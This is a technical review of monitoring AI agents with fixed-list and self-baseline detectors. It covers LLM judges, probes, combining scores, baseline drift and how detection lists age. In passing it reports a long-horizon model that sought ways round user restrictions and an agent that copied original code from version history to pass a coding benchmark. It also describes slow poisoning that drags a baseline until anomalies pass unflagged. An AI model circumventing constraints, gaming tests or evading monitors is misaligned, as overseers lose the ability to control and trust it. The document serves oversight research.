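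The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read each full transcript and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the run was to have failed. It gave 640 of the 660 runs a score of 100, including every successful one, so its false-positive rate was 100%. Its verdicts were still right 87% of the time because about 90% of the runs had failed.

The judge's earlier scores varied too little to rank the runs, so Naagarajan and Streif asked it for a yes or no instead and used the probability it gave to "failed" as the score. This produced 642 different values, but the judge still classified 99% of the runs as failures. The AUROC was 0.433, and the margin of error only just reached 0.5. On average, the judge gave "failed" a slightly higher probability for successful runs (95.5%) than for failed ones (93.7%).

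The transcripts didn't contain the information the judge needed. Success depended on the database, and for some tasks the correct action was to change nothing, so a polite transfer to a human could end either a good run or a bad one. A judge with a description of the task and access to the database would have had a much better chance of telling them apart, but would have cost more to run.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the baseline was built from runs that the database had already shown to be successful, while the judge received no examples. It also used only one fairly small model, with one prompt for each kind of score. But Naagarajan and Streif cite another study in which five judges with five prompting strategies never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on a newer version of the same benchmark. Judges scored much higher in the reward hacking results discussed earlier, where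 the cheating was usually visible in the text of the response.

### What labelled failures added

Naagarajan and Streif also trained a probe on labelled successes and failures, using the smaller set of 165 runs. The probe read the same activations as the baseline, averaged over each run, so of their comparisons this one came closest to changing only the kind of detector. They report an AUROC of 0.793 for the probe and 0.842 for the baseline.

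The gap is misleading, however, because the 0.842 comes from a baseline that included the successful runs the detector was scoring. When Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the baseline used to score it, the same detector's AUROC was 0.781. The probe had never seen the runs it was tested on, so it is fairer to compare its 0.793 with the detector's 0.781, and there are too few successes to distinguish those two scores.

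A tie is a good result for a detector that needs no examples of failure. The probe might do better than the detector with more data, because it had to fit 4,096 weights with only 21 successful runs to learn from. On the other hand, the probe was tested on the same kinds of failure it was trained on. The experiment doesn't test how the two compare on kinds of failure missing from the probe's training data, which a shop would want to know.

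The baseline needed few trusted runs to rank others well. On the 165 runs, the AUROC for activations stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five trusted runs, though these figures also come from the scoring method that gives higher results. Five runs are too few to set a threshold, since the lowest possible conformal p-value would be 1/6. A new team could therefore start ranking its runs by how suspicious they look long before it could promise a particular false-positive rate.

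Mistakes in choosing the trusted runs did little damage to this detector when it used activations. After Naagarajan and Streif added failing runs until they made up 30% of the trusted set, its AUROC went from 0.842 to 0.849. With text, it fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation baseline averages over steps, and a failing run's steps are mostly normal until the agent gives up. The text baseline uses one vector for each run, so it includes the apologetic ending of every failing run. Failures that affect every step might harm the activation baseline more.

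### How far these results extend

The agent gave up on most of its customers, so it was too unreliable for a shop to use. For the runs without a tool error, Naagarajan and Streif reported an AUROC of only 0.624 for activations. Text scored 0.582 on those runs, with a margin of error that included chance.

They also tested the method on arithmetic and financial questions. The agents had a calculator, and a confident wrong answer counted as a failure. In seven tests with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC for activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 and was higher than the AUROC for text in six. But run length matched or beat activations in three tests, so the case for activations over simple measures is weaker here than in the airline and shop tests.

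These results don't show how the detectors would perform on the strongest models of 2026, which complete far more of their tasks. A trial on a larger, 70-billion-parameter model had only 11 successful runs, and its margin of error ran from 0.71 to 0.94. Better agents would provide more trusted runs, but their remaining failures might be less obvious than giving up.

### Combining a list with a baseline

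A shop doesn't have to choose between the two kinds. Suppose it has a list that detects 90% of known failures and 10% of unseen ones, and flags 0.5% of good runs. Its baseline detects 50% of both sorts of failure and flags 5% of good runs. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the rates for the combinations follow from simple multiplication. With detection rates a and b:

- flagging a run if either detector flags it catches 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) of the failures
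- flagging a run only if both detectors flag it catches a × b

The same formulas give the false-positive rates.

| | Known failures caught | Unseen failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Baseline alone | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Either | 95% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Both | 45% | 5% | 0.025% |

Flagging on either detector raises the detection of unseen failures from 10% to 55%, which is the usual reason for adding a baseline to a list. The cost is easier to see in numbers of runs. Take a million runs with 900 known failures and 100 unseen ones:

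| | Failures caught | of which unseen | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 820 | 10 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Baseline alone | 500 | 50 | 49,950 | 1% |
| Either | 910 | 55 | 54,695 | 1.6% |
| Both | 410 | 5 | 250 | 62% |

Adding the baseline finds 90 more failures, half of them unseen, but also raises 49,700 more false flags, or about 550 for each extra failure. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the failure. The shop wouldn't read 550 good runs to find a refund that was £3 too high, but it might to find an agent leaking customers' addresses.

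Requiring both flags makes the list of suspects much shorter and more accurate, but it misses almost all unseen failures. A monitor can end up with this rule unintentionally. If a baseline first picks out the unusual runs and a judge with a fixed list then examines only those, a failure is reported only when both stages flag it. Reversing the order wouldn't help. To try to raise the 10%, the shop could ask the judge a broader question in the second stage, such as whether the run served the customer's interests.

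The baseline also adds more if the list catches fewer than 90% of known failures. If we replace the invented rates with Snort's measured rates of 54% for known failures and 17% for unseen ones, flagging on either detector would catch 77% of known failures and about 59% of unseen ones. The baseline would then be catching some failures that the list should have caught.

The shop can also treat the two kinds of flag differently. It could stop a refund when the list raises a flag, because those flags are fairly precise and identify the failure. It could use the baseline's scores only to rank last week's runs for an employee to read. The employee would read as many as time allowed, and the 49,950 false flags would not delay any customer.

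### When the detectors aren't independent

Real detectors often make the same mistakes. The table shows how much the results could change if each detector's rates stayed the same but the overlap between detectors was as small or as large as possible.

| | Known failures caught | Unseen failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 90–100% | 50–60% | 5–5.5% |
| Both | 40–50% | 0–10% | 0–0.5% |

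Whether the two detectors are independent hardly affects the rates for flagging a run when either one fires. But if they aren't independent, the false-positive rate for requiring both could be 20 times the 0.025% calculated above. At the shop, both detectors could easily flag the same good runs. For example, a customer who returns two items from one order a week apart sets off the rule against double refunds, and the run also differs from the baseline because few customers do this. If every good run that broke a rule was also unusual, requiring both flags would remove none of the list's false positives, and precision would be about 8% instead of 62%.

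Detectors can also share blind spots. For each type of attack in the 1999 DARPA evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues picked whichever of the 18 systems had detected it best, with no limit on false alarms. Even this hypothetical combination detected only 37 of the 58 types well.

Naagarajan and Streif measured overlap by comparing activations and text on the 144 failures in the smaller set, with each threshold set to flag 10% of good runs.

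| | Text flags it | Text misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations flag it** | 62 | 18 |
| **Activations miss it** | 28 | 36 |

Together, the two detectors caught 108 failures (75%), fewer than the roughly 120 (83%) expected from independent detectors with the same individual rates. Each found failures that the other missed. The activation detector caught tool calls that looked correct but contained invented details, such as the order number #W0000000. The text detector caught very short runs in which the agent handed the customer over immediately. Both are self-baseline detectors, though, and a fixed-list detector and a self-baseline detector might overlap less in what they catch.

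### Adding the scores together

The detectors in the invented example each give a yes or no. If detectors give scores, a monitor can add them up. Naagarajan and Streif converted signals from activations, text and tool errors to z-scores and added the three with equal weight. Three mildly suspicious signals can then add up to a flag. Suppose the threshold is 3 for a single signal and 6 for the total. A run that scores 2.5 on each signal would pass only the total threshold, with 7.5. A run that scores 5 on one signal and 0 on the others would pass only the single-signal threshold, so adding scores can also hide a failure that only one detector detects.

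On the smaller set of runs, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.857 for text alone, so combining the signals hardly improved the overall ranking. Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised the AUROC only to 0.862. The equal-weight version fell to 0.813 when each successful run was left out of the baseline it was scored against. Naagarajan and Streif say 0.813 is the figure to expect in deployment.

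The combination helped more where it matters most, at a low false-positive rate.

| Good runs flagged | Activations | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
| 10% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 79% | 71% |

At 5%, adding the scores caught noticeably more failures than either main signal alone. At 20%, text alone did better. These differences are uncertain, because 5% of 21 successful runs is only one run.

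Most of the combined detector's flags would still be wrong in ordinary use. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its precision would be 38% and 10% for the same two failure rates. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first, and keeping a record of its alerts so that nobody can quietly discard the failures it finds.

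## Shifting baselines and ageing lists

Most of these tests keep the monitored agent fixed, but in a real shop the supplier replaces the model, engineers add tools, and customers and thieves make new kinds of requests. Both kinds of detector were built for earlier conditions and get worse if nobody updates them.

Updating a self-baseline detector is itself risky. If the shop keeps the original trusted runs for good, as a *frozen baseline*, the detector goes on flagging every harmless change. The shop can instead keep replacing them with recent runs, as a *rolling baseline*, but then harmful drift slowly becomes part of the baseline and the detector stops flagging it.

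### A creeping number of look-ups

Suppose the refund agent averages 1.2 order look-ups per run, and the weekly average normally has a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent then starts opening orders it does not need to see, which raises the average by 0.02 each week. One detector compares each week with the original average of 1.2. Another compares it with the average of the previous eight weeks. Both flag a week if its z-score is above 3.

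| Week | Average look-ups | z-score, frozen baseline | z-score, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 26 | 1.72 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 2.24 | 20.8 | 1.8 |

The frozen baseline raises the alarm in week eight. The rolling one never does, although after a year the agent is making about 1,040 unnecessary look-ups a week. Its z-score gets stuck because the baseline climbs at the same speed as the agent. With a window of w weeks and a creep of c per week, the current week is always c(w + 1)/2 above the window's average, here 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09. The detector therefore reacts to how fast the agent is changing and not to how far it has gone. (If it also recalculated the standard deviation from the last eight weeks, it would be even less sensitive, because the creep itself would add to the spread.)

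Suppose the supplier releases a new model version that sensibly double-checks some orders, so the average jumps from 1.2 to 1.6 and stays there. The frozen baseline gives a z-score of 8 every week until somebody replaces it. The rolling baseline gives 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3, so it stops flagging after five weeks. It would also stop after five weeks if the extra look-ups were of strangers' orders, so the shop has that long to find out whether the change is harmless.

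A longer window detects slower creep but produces more weeks of false alarms after each harmless jump. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, also helps. Applied to the rolling z-scores with the same settings as before (k = 0.5, h = 5), it would raise an alarm in week eight. If the creep is slower than about 0.0056 look-ups a week, though, the rolling z-score settles under 0.5 and, random variation aside, CUSUM accumulates nothing.

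### Choosing how fast to update

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then using weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS's monitoring service lets customers choose fast, normal or slow adaptation, and exclude periods such as deployments from the training data. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* says that faster adaptation makes the detector more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. Both pages are useful for showing current practice, but neither gives measurements to support a particular interval.

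Someone who knows that the baseline is updated from recent behaviour can exploit the updates. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) found that, in network monitoring, raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave an attack a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

As one defence, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) suggests watching the false-positive rate and switching off updates when it passes a limit. If an attacker drags the baseline away from ordinary behaviour, that behaviour starts to look abnormal. The shop could keep a few hundred checked refunds from its first month and score them against every new baseline. Those refunds would look abnormal once the baseline had crept up to two look-ups per run. They would look just as abnormal after a harmless upgrade, so a person would still have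 to decide whether to resume the updates.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) gives a more optimistic view of retraining. It covers neural-network detectors for industrial control systems. The detectors mix some of their old training data with the new at each update, and the paper presents them as robust to this sort of poisoning. Mixing is a compromise between a frozen baseline and a rolling one, since the old data slow the baseline's drift without stopping it.

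### Changes of model, announced and silent

If the shop knows that something has changed, it can replace the baseline instead of letting it adapt by itself. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that a new model version invalidates the old baseline, and that keeping it leads to either false alarms or a false sense of coverage. Its drastic remedy is to suspend the agent, discard the baseline, build a new one through a fresh validation, and reinstate the agent only when it passes.

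A cheaper first step is to replay stored requests through both versions. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure for this, the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version)

If 15 of the shop's 500 stored requests end differently, for example with a refusal instead of a refund, D is 3%, and an employee can read those 15. D isn't a failure rate, because the new version may be right where they differ. It also doesn't count changes within the same type of outcome, such as refunding £30 instead of £40. Since models vary from one run to the next, the shop should also replay the requests through the old version twice to see how often outcomes change without an update.

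Suppliers don't always announce changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator. In May 2026, eight repetitions produced a strong effect, averaging 1.18 on the paper's scale. In June, eight more with the same protocol and dated model name all produced exactly zero. The paper infers an unannounced update, which seems plausible, but this is a single case.

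*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of silent infrastructure changes, but ordinary variation in the model's answers could also explain it.

### The boiling frog study

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether self-baseline detectors miss gradual changes, using four simulated robots that had learned to walk or run.

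For each robot, Hong trained a separate neural network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and its action. The prediction error served as the raw signal. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and provided a frozen baseline. After that, Hong corrupted the robot's velocity readings, either by an amount that grew steadily or by one that swung back and forth every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 intensities and three families of detector:

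- a z-score of the smoothed prediction error
- the variance of the error over the last 50 steps
- a check for errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline.

With steady drift, every detector caught almost nothing below a certain drift rate and almost everything slightly above it. This threshold varied a good deal. For one robot, HalfCheetah, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. The size of the world model made no real difference.

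With a frozen baseline, slower drift would probably have become visible too if the trials had been longer. Each trial left only 700 steps for drift to build up, so a rate of 0.0003 shifted the readings by only 0.21 in total.

No detector flagged the periodic drift at any intensity. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative swings cancelling, which leaves no sign of them in the prediction error. The periodic disturbances may also often have been too small to detect. The largest swing was 0.5, whereas steady drift at HalfCheetah's thresholds had reached between 0.2 and 2.8 by the end of the trial.

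The other two problems concern the robots more than the type of drift. Walker2d's readings were so noisy that detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of trials with practically no drift. At the drift rate Hong used for comparison, detectors with higher detection rates also had higher false-positive rates. Hopper, which has one leg, often fell before any alarm. At one intermediate drift intensity, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. Even with almost no drift, it fell in about half the trials.

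On the world model, CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of trials without drift. Its low false-alarm rate at the refund shop depended on z-scores that were independent and stable from week to week. The world model's errors changed over time even when nothing was wrong, and CUSUM added those changes up.

Hong cautions that the results may not extend beyond simulated walking with simple world models, and the drift was artificial. The thresholds and percentages don't apply to a refund agent, whose runs last only a few steps and don't involve physical movement. The logic of the Hopper result does apply, because an agent can leak a customer's address in one step, before a detector that waits for a trend has enough data to find one. The general worry about swings also applies. If the agent opens too many orders on weekdays and skips necessary look-ups at weekends, its weekly average may look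 normal. The shop could catch that by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, but only if somebody thought to make that comparison.

### A decline that starts inside the baseline

Both baselines in the look-up example began with good weeks. If a fault is present from the start, as the agent's missing deadline check was, even a frozen baseline includes it as normal behaviour.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) measured a case of this in long conversations. Three models kept track of budgets, stock, laboratory containers and project milestones over 100 turns, and every turn had an exact right answer. Each model had 30 dialogues. One version gave the model the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. The other gave it only the latest turn and a correct summary of the situation.

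| Model | Turns 1–5, full history | Turns 6–20, full history | Turns 21–100, full history | Turns 21–100, correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy collapsed with the full history even in dialogues where the questions never got harder. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period of good performance to use as a baseline. A baseline drawn from GPT-4o-mini's first 30 turns would have set normal accuracy at about 25%.

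A shop usually can't measure accuracy because it doesn't have the right answers, so Şenol also measured signals that don't need them. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated attempts at the same answer rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had come to reason quite consistently from a wrong account of the situation. Compared with a baseline built on those signals, the agent would have appeared, if anything, to be getting steadier.

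To calibrate a threshold, Şenol needed dialogues in which nothing changed, but accuracy collapsed in those too. As a result, for most detector settings, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms down to 5%.

There was no collapse with the correct summaries, so Şenol could test whether detectors flagged deliberate changes in question difficulty. One test, designed after the data were collected, used CUSUM with the first 30 turns of each dialogue as the baseline. Şenol set the alarm thresholds using data from GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other models.

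| Model | Signal | Alarms in 12 stationary dialogues | Alarms in 18 drifting dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coherence | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | Accuracy | 3 | 14 |
| Llama-3 70B | Coherence | 1 | 5 |

On Gemma, the accuracy detector caught 15 of the 18 drifting dialogues and the coherence detector caught eight. The coherence detector, the one a shop could use in practice, missed most of the changes on all three models. The accuracy threshold also transferred poorly to Llama, where it produced false alarms in a quarter of the stationary dialogues, compared with none on the model Şenol had set it on. Twelve dialogues are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since zero alarms out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%.

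An earlier rule for the coherence score, also developed on GPT-4o-mini, did worse. It flagged 11 of Llama's 18 drifting dialogues, but also six of its 12 stationary ones. So if the refund shop changes models, it should recalibrate the threshold along with the baseline.

Short records are part of the difficulty. Suppose a monitor averages right and wrong answers over the last 20 turns of m dialogues. To detect a drop 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, the drop has to be at least

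(1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(20m)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored as 1 or 0, before and after the change. Starting from 80% accuracy, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points for one dialogue, 10 for six and 5 for 18. In simulations with realistic detectors, which look many times and so need stricter thresholds, Şenol found that one dialogue revealed only drops of about 50 points. Pooling runs is easy for a shop that has 1,000 of them a week. It makes a common decline easier to see, though not a fault that affects one customer.

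The models in this study were small or old, and Şenol chose the difficulty so that they would make mistakes. A stronger model might keep track of 100 turns without trouble. But the problem with the reference period is general, and studying the agent's past more closely can't solve it. The shop has to check the trusted runs against something else, such as the right answers or the bank's records.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a way to do without healthy reference data. One of their measures checks whether what a system returns at one turn arrives at the next, and the correct result is known. Another estimates how much each message determines the reply, but its normal value differs between systems, so detecting a change still requires comparison with past behaviour. They did not test detection or false alarms.

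### How lists age

A fixed-list detector learns nothing from new runs unless somebody retrains it, so it won't gradually come to treat bad behaviour as normal, as a shifting baseline can, but it does become outdated as the failures change.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used ten months of chatbot prompts from 2023 to test how a jailbreak classifier ages. They trained it on the first month's jailbreaks and harmless requests and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

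Retraining fixed most of the problem without any new human labels. Each week, the classifier labelled the new prompts and was retrained on those labels. Over the whole period, this raised the detection rate from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, matching the rate from retraining on correct labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's variants still resembled examples the classifier had already been trained on. Starting from one week of labelled data instead of a month gave worse results.

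On two kinds of automated attack missing from the data, the retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn out a harmful answer. A detector that labels its own training data can follow a known failure as it changes, but it can't learn a new one that it fails to detect, because it labels the new attack harmless and then trains on that label.

A written list can age even if neither it nor the failures change, because the model that reads it changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When a newer version of a model received the same prompt, some judgements that had agreed with the human label no longer did. For nearly every family of models, a rigid step-by-step prompt lost more of these agreements than a simpler prompt. The paper suggests that a small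 shift in one step can change the verdict. The shop should therefore test an upgraded judge on old cases before using it, as it would an upgraded agent.

### Who adds to the list, and when

Somebody has to notice a new failure before it can go on a list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new failures noticed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had tested the model before letting some employees use it, but in use it did things the tests had not covered. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its actions also looked acceptable one at a time but not as a sequence.

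OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and that can pause the session and alert the user. This monitor is a fixed-list detector with a broad entry. OpenAI added the entry because of the incidents, but it covers many actions that didn't occur in them.

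To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The replay is good evidence that incidents can improve a list, but much weaker evidence that the list will catch a failure nobody has seen yet, because it used situations where OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. The account also gives no detection or false-positive rate, although it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

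The failures continue until somebody spots them, writes an entry and tests it. Suppose the refund agent starts snooping in two runs a week, and an employee reads 50 of the 1,000 weekly runs at random. The chance of reading at least one snooping run each week is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, so the first discovery takes about ten weeks on average, by which time the agent has snooped about 20 times. If comparison with a baseline puts both runs among the week's 50 strangest, an employee who reads those 50 instead finds them in the first week. Much of a baseline's value may come from shortening this delay.

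### Turning anomalies into list entries

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for this kind of discovery. It works like this:

1. Split each run into single actions and have a language model summarise what each action was for, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. Turn the summaries into vectors and plot them on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together.
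3. Compare two or more groups of runs, and highlight the areas where one group has many more actions than the others.
4. Show a person examples from those areas, and let that person decide whether anything is wrong.

The groups can be different models on one task or one model under different conditions. If the groups are the same agent's runs from last month and this month, the tool monitors the agent against its own past behaviour.

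On Commit0, a coding test in which agents rewrite missing code, the map showed that one model spent an unusual amount of time in the project's version history, where it was copying the original code. After the test's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores also fell. Across three such datasets, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would find the first confirmed problem within about four actions, compared with six to 91 in a random order.

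A judge might well have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another coding test, the model classified it as routine. It identified the problem only after reading a report that described it.

Once a person has confirmed an anomaly, it can become a rule, a set of labelled examples or a line in a judge's prompt. Zhong and colleagues picked six cheating actions that the tool had found, wrote a comment explaining each, and added them to a prompt that already told judges to look for cheating.

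| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 5%. The examples helped the two weaker judges rank the runs but made the best judge much worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it focused on the six patterns and gave less attention to everything else. A longer list isn't always better, so the shop should test each new entry on runs that a person has already checked.

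The Compass detector compares prompts with hand-written examples of good and bad practice. Before it adopts new examples based on users' corrections, Wang has it run the full evaluation on both the old and new sets. But the corrections mainly cover prompts the detector had already flagged.

### Failures that nobody reviews

If the baseline flags a snooping run and nobody reads the alert, nobody will add the failure to the list. A frozen baseline will at least flag the next such run too. A rolling baseline adds the run to its trusted set, and after enough of these runs, it stops flagging them. Keeping flagged runs out of the trusted set until a person has reviewed them prevents this, but then harmless changes such as the courier bookings also have to wait for review.

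A reviewer who opens only flagged runs won't see a failure that neither detector flags, so the agent could go on rounding down refunds for years. Hodoscope can miss failures too, because misbehaviour that is equally common in every group doesn't stand out, and misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

The shop can find such failures only through something outside both detectors, such as customers' complaints, the bank's records or an employee who reads a random sample of unflagged runs. If the employee checks 300 of these properly and finds nothing wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unflagged runs are failures. But the employee has to know the returns policy well enough to notice that nobody checked the deadline.
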